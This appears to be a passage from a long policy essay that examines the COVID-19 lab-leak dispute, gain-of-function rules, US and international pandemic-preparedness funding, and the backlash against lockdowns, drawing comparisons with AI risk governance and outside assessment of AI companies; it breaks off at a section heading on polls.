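They were much less certain in their private messages, which congressional investigators and freedom-of-information requests later brought out. On 31 January Andersen told Fauci that some features of the virus had made him and several colleagues consider whether it had been engineered. The next day Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, convened a call with the scientists, Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). That night, according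 to *Nobody Needed a Bribe* (Hart, 2026), Andersen wrote to his future co-authors that "the lab escape version of this is so friggin' likely".

The main difficulty was that, without evidence of deliberate engineering, nobody could distinguish natural evolution from a laboratory escape. Rambaut told his co-authors this on 2 February, according to Lyons-Weiler in *Names Missing from the COVID “Proximal Origins” Paper*. He also worried about what would happen if they accused Chinese researchers of an accidental release. Months after publication, Andersen was still writing privately that they could not rule out a laboratory origin, according to Watson (2026) in *NIH Targets Fauci’s Secret Role In Lab Leak Cover-Up Paper*. Both accounts come from writers hostile to the “Proximal Origins” paper.

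The paper's conclusion was therefore stronger than its argument. Virologists are well placed to judge whether a genome looks engineered. But a wild virus that a scientist caught from a sample would also have a natural genome, so the genome is little help in judging whether that kind of accident happened. That requires knowing what the laboratories had stored, how carefully staff worked and who fell ill, and the five authors had no special access to that information.

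Critics also say the paper's authors hid who helped them. In November 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, the current NIH director, asked *Nature Medicine* to investigate whether Fauci, Collins and Farrar were secret contributors and to consider a retraction. The record supports part of this complaint. Farrar circulated drafts and asked Andersen to change "unlikely" to "improbable" in one sentence, and the paper doesn't acknowledge him. House Democrats had also found that Farrar led the drafting, and Garry once wrote that Farrar "should be author", according to Disinformation Chronicle's *NIH Demands Answers From Nature Medicine Over Ghostwritten COVID Origins Paper*. Fauci and Collins deny editing the paper, and no released draft or email shows that either of them wrote a sentence of it.

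The paper's authors reject the ghostwriting accusation. Andersen told the Los Angeles Times for *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) that only the listed authors drafted, wrote and edited the paper, and Holmes called the accusation "baseless nonsense". They had testified that they sent drafts to the three officials mostly as a courtesy. *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* (Sanders, 2026) argues that Bhattacharya's letter offers no evidence and that the journal should refuse its demand for an investigation. Bhattacharya has long resented Fauci for dismissing his proposal to let COVID-19 spread widely to build up immunity.

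### Three explanations

Conflict of interest is the simplest explanation for the scientists' public certainty. It fits the *Lancet* letter best, because Daszak had a direct stake that he did not disclose, and it fits "Proximal Origin" less well. If the scientists and officials had set out to protect virology, Andersen would hardly have taken his suspicion of engineering to Fauci, whose institute funded much of the field. By Andersen's account, Fauci told him to consider publishing if he believed the virus came from a laboratory. Fauci also urged the scientists to take serious concerns to the authorities, including the FBI. A milder form of the conflict could still have affected the scientists. NIH grants supported some of their work, and they may have found it easier to accept evidence that cleared their own profession.

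The explanation best supported by the scientists' own words is that they feared feeding a political attack. In his message of 2 February, Rambaut connected what the paper should say to the trouble an accusation would cause. According to Watson, Collins worried about "international harmony" and the "voices of conspiracy". The fear was reasonable, because a weakly supported accusation against China could have cut off the flow of data and put scientists in danger. But if it led the scientists to leave their doubts out of the paper, it did a lot of damage, because the messages became public anyway and gave critics more to attack than an honest paragraph about uncertainty would have.

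The authors say they judged the evidence honestly, starting with a suspicion, checking it, and finding that the odd features also occur in related viruses. Scientists are supposed to change their minds like this. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) point out in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* that SAGO later considered an animal source the best-supported explanation and found no scientific evidence for deliberate manipulation. The survey also suggests that most specialists, including those not involved in the dispute, agree with them about which origin is more likely.

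These explanations are compatible and seem to cover different parts of what happened. Honest judgement can explain why the authors favoured a natural origin, but it does not easily explain why they called every laboratory scenario implausible when at least two of them were privately saying they could not exclude one. Fear probably accounts for much of the difference between their public and private statements. A handful of messages cannot prove this, because people write loosely to colleagues and the authors saw new data between February and March.

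The accusers' record is not much better. In 2023 a whistleblower told House Republicans that the CIA had paid six analysts to drop their view that the virus came from a laboratory. Hart, who had repeated the story, withdrew it in 2026 after Jim Erdman, a CIA officer who favours the laboratory account, testified that nobody had bribed the analysts. Disinformation Chronicle's *Reporting Blackout on CIA Whistleblower Underlines Why I Don’t Trust Legacy Media* reports that Erdman did accuse Fauci of steering the agencies towards a list of scientists with conflicts of interest, including those who wrote "Proximal Origin". DiResta found that Fauci had recommended experts, but that analysts questioned whether to take a policymaker's advice on whom to consult. One official also wrote that the agencies had consulted every expert whom Republicans accused them of ignoring.

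### What happened to gain-of-function research?

The dispute over gain-of-function research predates COVID-19. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, organised an open letter against the most dangerous experiments. The US government paused funding for some of them that year and lifted the pause in 2017, with a new system of review. Biology therefore had insiders who warned about its risks, although Lipsitch studied epidemics and did not make his living from the experiments he criticised.

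Experts would support stricter rules if they knew that research had caused the pandemic. In the survey, 74% said that proof of a research accident would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection, compared with 46% for proof of a natural origin. Most of the people in that 74% who made suggestions wanted more oversight and regulation, so virologists had much to lose if the pandemic was traced to research. In the general comments, 18 people asked for tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, while ten warned that excessive safety measures could stifle research needed in the next pandemic.

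The case for oversight doesn't depend on settling the origin. The survey's average estimate was a 21% chance that research caused the pandemic, which killed 25 million people, so the expected toll is about five million. Using the lower median estimate, it is still up to 2.5 million. Counting COVID-19 as a fifth of a research accident over the past century gives a yearly rate of about 0.2% for such accidents, the same as the forecasters' final estimate for any large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A full calculation would also include the value of the research, which nobody has measured well. Jeffrey Sachs, who chaired the *Lancet*'s COVID-19 commission, considered both origins viable and said in *Origins of the Pandemic Webinar* that regulation lagged far behind the research.

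Little changed for five years, and the public's indifference surprised Ord. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries that Washington considers hostile or poorly supervised. It also told agencies to suspend such research at home until a stricter policy was ready, gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy, and allowed the government to cut off institutions that break the rules for up to five years. The order's effect depends heavily on how officials define "dangerous", because the definition could be broad enough to stop routine vaccine work or so narrow that it stops hardly anything. For privately funded research, the order only asked for a strategy.

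The order partly meets the test that Soares set for governments, but it falls well short of the global ban he had in mind. It came from a president who already blamed a Chinese laboratory, so it is better evidence about American politics than about whether governments learn from disasters. Other countries can carry on as before. In 2025, researchers at the Wuhan institute reported handling a newly identified bat coronavirus, which can enter human cells, at the second of four laboratory safety levels with some extra precautions. SAGO recommended that countries consider putting such viruses in a higher risk group.

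### Do AI researchers have the same problem?

AI researchers also have a stake in how dangerous their field appears, since many of them own shares in companies that would lose money under strict regulation. Even so, a good number of them warn that their work could end in catastrophe, whereas the virologists were reassuring about theirs. Sceptics accuse these AI researchers of overstating the danger.

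A warning that goes against the speaker's interests normally deserves more weight than a reassurance that serves them. We learn little when a virologist says that laboratories are safe, because a virologist would probably say so even if they weren't. Somebody building AI who says that it might kill everyone has an obvious incentive to say the opposite.

Sceptics reply that a warning can work as advertising, because a product that might take over the world also sounds like a very good product. Strict rules can also hurt small competitors more than the large companies that ask for them. And some of the people who warn are safety researchers, whose jobs exist because others take the risk seriously. These points reduce the value of the warnings, but they explain some warnings better than others. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn people is not advertising anything, and academics who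 have the same worry but own no shares in AI companies have less to gain.

Another useful distinction is between people who do risky work and people who study its risks. In the 2022 tournament, the experts on biological risk and on AI were far more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were, probably in part because many of the experts chose their subject out of worry. In early 2020 the public heard mostly from virologists, who were more likely to do risky work than to study its dangers. In AI the same person often does both, so the warnings are better informed, but it is harder to judge the person's motives for giving them.

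Outsiders are not always better judges either. The tournament's experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by less than the superforecasters did, although virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Insiders are probably most useful on narrow technical questions, such as whether a genome looks engineered or whether a model can do a certain task. They have less of an advantage in judging how often organisations have accidents, and almost none in judging how much risk the public should accept.

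### What would outside assessment look like?

An outside assessment of a suspected laboratory accident would resemble a plane crash investigation. Investigators who take no money from the laboratory or its funders would have the right to see freezer inventories, staff health records and safety audits within days, before anyone could lose or alter them. They would consult virologists but write the conclusions themselves. SAGO had some of these features. Its 27 specialists came from many countries and met 52 times in various formats, but it had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. It couldn't get raw data from China, and the United States also declined to share the evidence behind its intelligence reports.

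The American agencies handled one conflict of interest sensibly. When they looked for outside reviewers for their 2021 assessment, an official ruled out Fauci, reportedly because he would appear conflicted, according to DiResta. ODNI's *COVID-19 Release Part 2* (2026) includes emails from July 2021 in which officials discuss several names, and one email contains the words "Not Fauci". By January 2025 the agencies were planning a new panel of outside experts to study the origin independently, but the released memo doesn't name any members, and there is no public sign that the panel ever met. Secrecy limits how much anyone else can check. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that a retired CIA officer disputes the government's claim that it cannot release more.

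Outside assessors of AI would need similar access to unreleased models, training records and logs of what went wrong. Companies hold all of these, much as the Wuhan laboratories held their own records, and would have the same reasons to be slow to share them after a serious accident. Assessors would therefore need a right of access before any accident happened. They would also need enough technical skill to know what to ask for, and such people are hard to find because the companies employ so many of them. It would help to pay assessors from public funds and to bar them from holding shares in the companies or taking jobs there for some years.

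AI is easier to assess in one respect, because outsiders can run the same test on a model as often as they like, while COVID-19 began only once and the evidence from late 2019 may be gone for good. Such tests can show what current systems can do, but not whether people could control a much more capable one. Outsiders have no such system to inspect yet, so they can only check the insiders' reasoning and whether it matches what the insiders tell one another in private.

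## Did the pandemic bring lasting attention and money to preventing the next one?

A government can restrict risky research cheaply, but stockpiles, laboratories and vaccine platforms need money every year. If COVID-19 had frightened governments into paying for them, biosecurity would have become less neglected, and effective altruists would have had less reason to fund it.

People in biosecurity expected a cycle of panic and neglect, a pattern so familiar that a World Bank paper takes its title from it. According to Ord, they planned for this by wanting the money raised during the panic to cover many kinds of pandemic, not just a second COVID-19, and to be ring-fenced so that nobody could divert it once memories faded. Both precautions depended on a lot of money arriving at the start, and Ord thinks it never did.

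### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

President Biden's 2021 infrastructure plan included $30 billion for biosecurity and preparedness. By August, the Senate's infrastructure bill included none of that money, and a separate Democratic spending bill had about $5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021). Common Dreams (2021) quoted Gabriel Bankman-Fried, of the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics, as saying that having to fight for the $30 billion after COVID-19 "defies belief".

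A month later the administration asked for more. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparing vaccines, treatments and tests for any family of virus. A single office would manage the work, as NASA had managed the Apollo programme. Lander cited an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the United States $16 trillion, about 245 times the price of the plan. He thought another serious pandemic, which could be worse than COVID-19, was reasonably likely to come soon, possibly within a decade. He wanted at least $15 billion from the spending bill to get started, and said he was "very optimistic" about getting it.

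The spending bill contained $15.8 billion for pandemic preparedness when House Democrats introduced it on 27 September. By 10 November they had cut this to $3 billion, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). They were under pressure to reduce the cost of the whole bill, but they cut preparedness by 81% while halving the bill. The bill never became law. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reported that Anita Cicero, deputy director of the Center for Health Security, had worried that the White House plan would end up as "a smart unfunded mandate", which is roughly what happened.

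In March 2022 the Biden administration tried again, requesting $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The request was for mandatory funding, which a law commits in advance, outside the yearly spending bills. That same month, Congress dropped even the money for the ongoing pandemic from its 2022 spending law, reportedly because some members objected to paying for it with unspent relief funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 COVID-19 Supplemental Appropriations for HHS*. In December Congress passed a set of preparedness measures with no major new funding. Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, welcomed the measures but feared that people would think Congress had "checked that box", according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic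 prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022).

| When | Proposal | Money for future pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Biden's infrastructure plan | $30 billion |
| August 2021 | Democratic spending bill, according to Senate aides | About $5 billion |
| 3 September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years |
| 27 September 2021 | Spending bill as introduced | $15.8 billion |
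| November 2021 | Spending bill as revised | $3 billion |
| March 2022 | Budget request for 2023 | $88.2 billion over 5 years |
| 2024 | Budget request for 2025 | $20 billion |

The last request would have given $10.5 billion to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the main US agency for health emergencies. ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request* shows no mandatory preparedness money for the agency in 2023 or 2024. The White House proposed crisis-level funding, but Congress did not provide it, so on this evidence Ord is right about the United States.

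### The ordinary budgets

Congress did raise the yearly budgets of the agencies involved. ASPR received $2.8 billion for 2022, $325 million more than in 2021, according to Federal Budget IQ (2022). For 2026 it received $3.69 billion, according to OncoDaily's *$48.7 Billion for Research, $116.8 Billion for HHS*. Its budget has therefore grown by about $1.2 billion, or roughly half, since 2021, although inflation accounts for nearly half of the increase. The largest gain went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of ASPR that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments. BARDA's budget grew from $597 million in 2021 to $1.05 billion in 2026, and the national stockpile's grew from $705 million to $1 billion.

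The White House plan would have added $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year to existing spending, and ASPR's increase is 13% to 19% of that. The CDC's core budget also stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion for a decade before rising in 2022 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and it was $9.2 billion in 2024. Counting this increase too would roughly double the percentage, but the CDC's budget also covers much that is unrelated to pandemics, such as cancer screening and work on smoking.

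After 2023 the growth nearly stopped. In March 2024 Congress gave BARDA another $65 million and the stockpile another $15 million, while renewal of the main US preparedness law remained stalled, according to Axios (2024). Congress also cut US aid for health security abroad by $200 million, or 22%, according to GHTC's *March budget madness*.

The budgets then held fairly steady until 2026, which is better than one would expect from the cycle of panic and neglect. For 2027, the Trump administration has asked Congress to cut several of them. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $654 million for BARDA, a 38% cut that would undo most of the growth since 2021. It would also cut $125 million from Project BioShield, which buys treatments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and $62 million from the stockpile.

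These cuts may be smaller than they look, because the table does not adjust for programmes that move from one budget line to another. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, and a new line for management would receive $290 million. Together these increases slightly exceed the three cuts, so the administration may be relabelling much of the money. The CDC's core budget would fall to $5.5 billion, below its level in any year since 2011, but that request also moves some CDC programmes to other agencies. Congress can ignore these numbers, as it ignored Biden's. But the administration already cancelled mRNA vaccine work in 2025 without waiting for a new budget.

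US agencies estimate that they need much more than either budget provides. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that they want $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029, while flat funding would give them $20 billion. Agencies have every reason to ask for more than they expect to get, and the total also covers antibiotic resistance and nuclear threats, but the shortfall is larger than anything Congress has added since COVID-19.

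### Britain and the Pandemic Fund

Ord also considered British spending on future pandemics disappointing, though less so than American spending. In September 2026 the British government told a United Nations meeting that it was investing £78 million in the response to Ebola and up to £100 million in CEPI, the vaccine partnership, according to Newsroom America (2026). The CEPI money comes to at most £20 million a year over the partnership's five-year plan. These are Britain's most recent promises, and both are for work abroad rather than for laboratories or stockpiles in Britain, so they do not show whether Ord's judgement still holds.

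The main new international institution is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts. It started in November 2022 and gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its initial $2 billion came from 27 contributors, including governments and philanthropies (The Pandemic Fund, *Inaugural Progress Report 2023–2024*). In the second round of grants, 136 countries asked for more than $4.5 billion when $500 million was available (The Pandemic Fund, *Investment Case 2025-2027*, 2024). Requests for nine times the available money suggest that a larger fund would have had plenty to pay for, even though countries ask for more when the money is free.

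The fund, created so that countries would not forget about pandemics, then tried to raise another $2 billion. By the end of a pledging event in Brazil in late 2024, it had promises of $982 million, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. Ravelo (2024), in *US pledges $667M to the Pandemic Fund*, reported that the United States had promised up to $667 million of that, more than everyone else combined, and that its promise depended on Congress. Congress had just cut health security aid.

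The 2026 Ebola outbreak also showed that emergencies can draw on money meant for preparedness. In June the Pandemic Fund's board released up to $220.6 million for the response, of which up to $175.7 million came from existing grants in nine countries, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The money is not wasted, because laboratories and trained staff are useful both during an outbreak and after it. But a country that spends its preparedness grant on an emergency has less left for the grant's other goals, and small funds will have to choose between response and preparedness whenever an outbreak occurs.

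### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, five years after COVID-19 spread around the world. It still has no legal force, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies develop from them. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, which would make it very hard to tell which companies owed anything. Poorer countries would then be giving away their data with no guarantee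 of a vaccine. Rich countries have a reasonable concern that scientists who must sign a contract before reading a genome may start work later. In 2020, vaccine work could begin at once because the genome was published early.

Negotiators did not finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by its deadline, the WHO assembly of May 2026, and received another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that some delegations agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Its publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries. After a further round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate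 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target, and ratification would take longer still.

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, four months before the World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement. The United States is therefore unlikely to be bound by the agreement's terms on sharing vaccines. This makes the agreement less useful to other countries, because the United States has paid for most of the world's work on vaccine platforms.

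Governments have done somewhat better at updating older rules. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which set out how countries report outbreaks. But the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the draft declaration for a meeting of world leaders in September 2026, still describes the world as "insufficiently prepared". At that meeting, which followed a similar one in 2023, the leaders renewed their commitments, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*.

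### Donors and the public

In the summer of 2020, SoGive, which analyses charities for donors, interviewed senior staff at four groups that worked on the worst biological risks. It found little change in donors' willingness to fund work on existential biological risks, although its analysts had expected an influx of donations to have reduced the field's need for more. They concluded that the field had become, if anything, slightly more attractive to fund.

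The answers varied. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed to large pledges from Bill Gates and Jack Dorsey, but worried that donors would concentrate on natural diseases. Cicero had seen a modest increase in funding, mostly from effective altruists, and didn't know whether it would last. Stanford's biosecurity programme had seen no noticeable increase, though it had made little effort to ask for money. This is a sample of only four conversations, held within months of the first lockdowns, when donors were busy with the emergency.

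Enough time has passed to check the survey's forecasts. Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk guessed that governments would be open to change for perhaps three to five years. US budgets stopped growing after 2023, close to the early end of her range. SoGive was more hopeful than the people it interviewed, and thought preparedness funding would stay safe for much longer than after earlier pandemics, perhaps long enough to become hard to cut. That was about right until 2026, at least for annual US budgets, but SoGive seems to have overestimated how much funding there would be.

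Three of the four groups also mentioned that COVID-19 might inspire someone to use disease as a weapon. SoGive was sceptical because the pandemic also showed potential attackers that they could not keep themselves safe. SoGive barely changed its view of the overall risk.

Public interest is harder to track than budgets. Axios wrote in March 2024 that most of the country, and much of Congress, had moved on from pandemics. This was a reporter's impression, but Congress's behaviour is consistent with it. When Democrats had to shrink their bill in 2021, they cut preparedness more deeply than most of the rest, even though the Delta variant was still killing Americans. They presumably did not expect many voters to punish them. One reason may be that people don't know when they have been spared a pandemic, but parents and patients notice when they lose a subsidy.

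### How neglected is biosecurity now?

A rough calculation shows how much the new money changed the case for private funding. Before COVID-19, Lewis estimated that the world usefully spent about $1 billion a year against the worst outbreaks, when the US government was spending about $3 billion on biosecurity of all kinds. If a third of ASPR's extra $1.2 billion is useful against the worst outbreaks, the total would rise to $1.4 billion.

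Economists often assume that each doubling of spending on a problem buys the same amount of progress, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. On that assumption, because useful spending is now 1.4 times its 2019 level, an extra dollar does 71% as much good as it did then. If Congress had funded the White House plan in full, useful spending would have reached $3.2 billion to $4.1 billion, and an extra dollar would do only a quarter to a third as much good as in 2019, which would have given private donors a strong reason to fund other problems instead. The actual drop of 29% is much smaller than the uncertainty in Ord's estimates, which he thinks could be off by a factor of three.

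The drop is probably smaller than 29% for the kinds of pandemic that longtermists worry about most. The White House plan covered every virus family, but Beth Cameron, Biden's senior official for biodefence, said on the press call that it left out measures against bioterrorism and biological weapons, which the administration was reviewing separately. Even if Congress had approved the $65.3 billion, it would have done little to stop anyone from starting a pandemic on purpose, although faster vaccines and tests might have helped against an engineered one.

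More of the yearly budget goes to familiar threats than to unknown ones. In 2026 ASPR has $308 million for pandemic flu, while BARDA's programme for "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease not yet identified, has $10 million, less than 1% of BARDA's budget (ASPR, 2026). Project BioShield's $850 million is for defence against attacks, mainly with agents that governments already know, such as anthrax and smallpox. The gap is smaller than these budget labels suggest, because a stockpiled mask works against any airborne germ and a flexible vaccine platform can be adapted to a new virus. But work that would help against a germ designed to get past existing medicine still depends on a few small programmes.

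Megan Palmer, who then helped to run Stanford's biosecurity programme, expected this in 2020. She told SoGive that governments tend to prepare for whatever happened last, so they would probably strengthen defences against natural outbreaks and pay less attention to deliberate and accidental ones. Private donors who want to reduce existential risk therefore have almost as much reason to fund biosecurity as they had in 2019. Whether they should choose it over AI also depends on how much money went to AI in the same years.

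## Did the backlash against COVID-19 restrictions make precautionary AI policy harder?

While Congress was dropping preparedness money from its bills, many state legislatures were taking away powers that officials had used against COVID-19. That reaction could matter for AI too, because most plans for reducing AI risk call for governments to restrict something valuable because of a harm that has not happened yet. People who regret the lockdowns may not want to hear that argument again.

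The hypothesis is that costly restrictions, which governments justified with uncertain forecasts, made people less willing to accept precautions against speculative harms in general. For this to be true, distrust must have spread beyond health agencies to AI policy, which had nothing to do with lockdowns. If it has, people who turned against the restrictions should support AI rules less than similar people who didn't, and opponents of AI rules should be reminding voters of the lockdowns.

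### Limits on health powers

The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University found that legislators in every state except Iowa and South Dakota introduced bills in 2021 to limit executive power in a health emergency. By 20 May 2022, 21 states had such laws in force. Fourteen states had limited the powers of governors, state agencies and local officials alike (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022). Utah capped how long emergency orders could last, North Dakota required elected officials to approve some health officers' actions, and Tennessee stopped its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination.

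*Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023) gives a wider count that includes bills to expand health powers. Legislators introduced 1,531 bills in under 17 months and passed 191.

Medical Xpress (2021) reported that September that Republican legislators in more than half of the states, spurred by voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates, had led the effort to limit these powers. At least 17 states had banned vaccine mandates or passports or made them easier to avoid, and at least nine had banned or limited mask mandates. Many of these measures took effect while hospital admissions in some areas were rising to their highest level of the pandemic.

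The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) warned that many of the laws would significantly weaken the response to future pandemics. Some will do more damage than others. A time limit like Utah's still lets a governor act in the first week, when speed matters most, and arguably restores ordinary democratic control after that. Requiring approval from elected officials could delay the initial response by days. Tennessee's ban applies to COVID-19 vaccination, so it would not by itself stop a vaccine mandate for a new disease.

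These laws are good evidence that burdensome precautions against disease can make voters less willing to allow such precautions again. They don't show whether the same voters became warier of precautions in other areas of policy.

### Trust in scientists

According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023, then rose to 77% in October 2025. Nearly all of the lasting change was among Republicans, whose confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely moved since. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats. The parties were much closer before the pandemic. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) reports 82% for Republicans in January 2019,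 when the figure for all adults was 86%.

The restrictions may not be the main cause of the fall in trust in scientists, because Pew found that confidence in all eight groups it asked about fell between 2020 and 2023. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, where the share of people with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% for 50 years. The share with a great deal of confidence, however, dropped sharply in 2022.

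Trust also fell in other countries. The Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140,000 people, found that 77% had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025 (Gale, *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*). The share with strong trust fell by 16 percentage points among people struggling financially and by 10 among those living comfortably. The survey doesn't show why trust fell, but Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, thinks the politicisation of science during the pandemic probably contributed.

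People can think scientists are honest and still not want them to make policy. Opinions about scientists' role in policy would matter more for AI than opinions about their honesty. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024).

Trust in the CDC has changed much more, and much more recently. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) found that 50% of adults trusted the agency's health recommendations in spring 2026, down from 77% a year earlier. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026). Adkins's *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (2026) reports that the share of adults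 rating the agency excellent or good in Gallup's polling fell from 66% in 2003 to 26% in September 2026.

The lockdowns cannot explain a change that came five years later and went in opposite directions in the two parties. The agency had new leaders, and many people's trust in it seems to depend on who runs it.

### *In Covid's Wake*

The most prominent scholarly critique of the restrictions is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They argue that before 2020 experts doubted that measures such as closures and quarantines would do much against a pandemic, then dropped those doubts within weeks. In their account, the people who pushed for restrictions could mostly work from home, while poorer people bore much of the burden. They also argue that influential officials relied on models that included deaths but not other harms, such as lost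 schooling. Macedo and Lee compared states and found that stricter rules had no overall effect on death rates. They also accuse experts and officials of stifling dissent.

Their main example of stifled dissent is the Great Barrington Declaration of autumn 2020, in which Bhattacharya and two others proposed letting people at low risk live normally while protecting the vulnerable. Peterson (2025), in a sympathetic review, writes that nothing in the declaration departed from what was scientifically probable, and that Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci persuaded news outlets and social media platforms to ignore the three.

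The legal scholar Wendy Parmet, who helped write a March 2020 open letter about the pandemic response that Macedo and Lee criticise, gives the most careful reply in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026). She concedes that experts were wrong about masks and airborne spread, that the interests of schoolchildren counted for too little, and that Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate were troubling. But she points out that governors imposed the restrictions and most governors were Republicans. By the summer of 2020, most governors were already closer to the declaration's position than to that of its critics. Many states reopened bars before schools, which suggests that the hospitality industry had more influence than professors.

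She also doubts the finding on death rates, because infections cross state lines and the comparison doesn't seem to account for how well people complied. She cites a 2024 review that found lockdowns reduced the harm from COVID-19 but had notable unwanted effects. A critique in The New Atlantis cites an economist who analysed over a hundred studies and found that lockdowns had at best a marginal effect on deaths. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon, because people changed their behaviour both before and after the orders, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the orders themselves.

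The angriest reply came from Jonathan Howard, a neurologist, in Science-Based Medicine. He objects that the declaration's authors expected herd immunity within three to six months, and that no country has reached it since. Howard admits that he read only the book's chapter on the declaration.

The book's best point for AI policy is that officials who counted only the deaths a restriction might prevent made it look better than it was, and lost credibility when people felt its other effects. Someone who wants to delay advanced AI should expect voters to ask what they would lose by the delay, such as earlier access to medical treatments.

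### From lockdowns to AI

*How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate's essay for the Brownstone Institute, a centre of opposition to COVID-19 restrictions, explicitly connects the pandemic response to AI policy. Bate describes the pandemic as "a live experiment in expert-driven governance under uncertainty". He argues that institutions under pressure chose the most drastic measures, treated dissent as immoral, and seldom admitted mistakes because doing so hurt their reputations. He sees the same dynamics in debates about AI. He warns that fear of what a terrorist or a rogue state might do with AI could lead to permanent central control over computing and research, by governments that he believes have just shown how badly they handle such power.

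Bate does not deny that AI is risky, but he thinks only governments and international bodies could restrain it, and those are the institutions he trusts least to use the power sparingly and give it back. This distrust is a serious problem for anyone who wants a global agreement on AI, which would need inspectors with a lot of authority.

Two parts of his argument are weak. He writes that institutions rarely surrender extraordinary powers willingly, but within about two years 21 states passed laws to limit theirs. He also thinks that liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies better than anything restrains governments. That may be true of ordinary products, but nobody can sue a company after an existential catastrophe, and the AI pessimists he summarises expect competition to make somebody cut corners.

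Few other critics of the lockdowns seem to have applied the argument to AI, although some have attacked precaution more generally. In its strict form, the precautionary principle allows a new technology only if its makers can show that it will do no harm or can keep the harm below a set level. Collateral Global, a group critical of lockdowns, argued that the principle was no help in 2020 because both acting and not acting could have been catastrophic. An opinion piece in The Hill warned that precautionary climate policy would hurt the economy much more than the shutdowns had.

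Opponents of AI rules did not need COVID-19 to come up with this argument, because the legal scholar Cass Sunstein was criticising the precautionary principle long before 2020. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains his view that people who hate losses more than they enjoy gains will dwell on the harm a technology might do and overlook the benefits that restrictions would take away. AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell, uses the precautionary principle to describe AI regulation so far.

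Other writers draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. In 2020 Krakovna complained that governments had waited too long to act on COVID-19, and she expected them to do the same with AI. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026) calls opposition to the precautionary principle a fad and a major mistake, and asks readers to imagine a far deadlier airborne virus that spreads before symptoms appear. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicts that people will turn against AI itself, because public alarm about new technologies has usually increased demands for government to step in.

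### What the polls show

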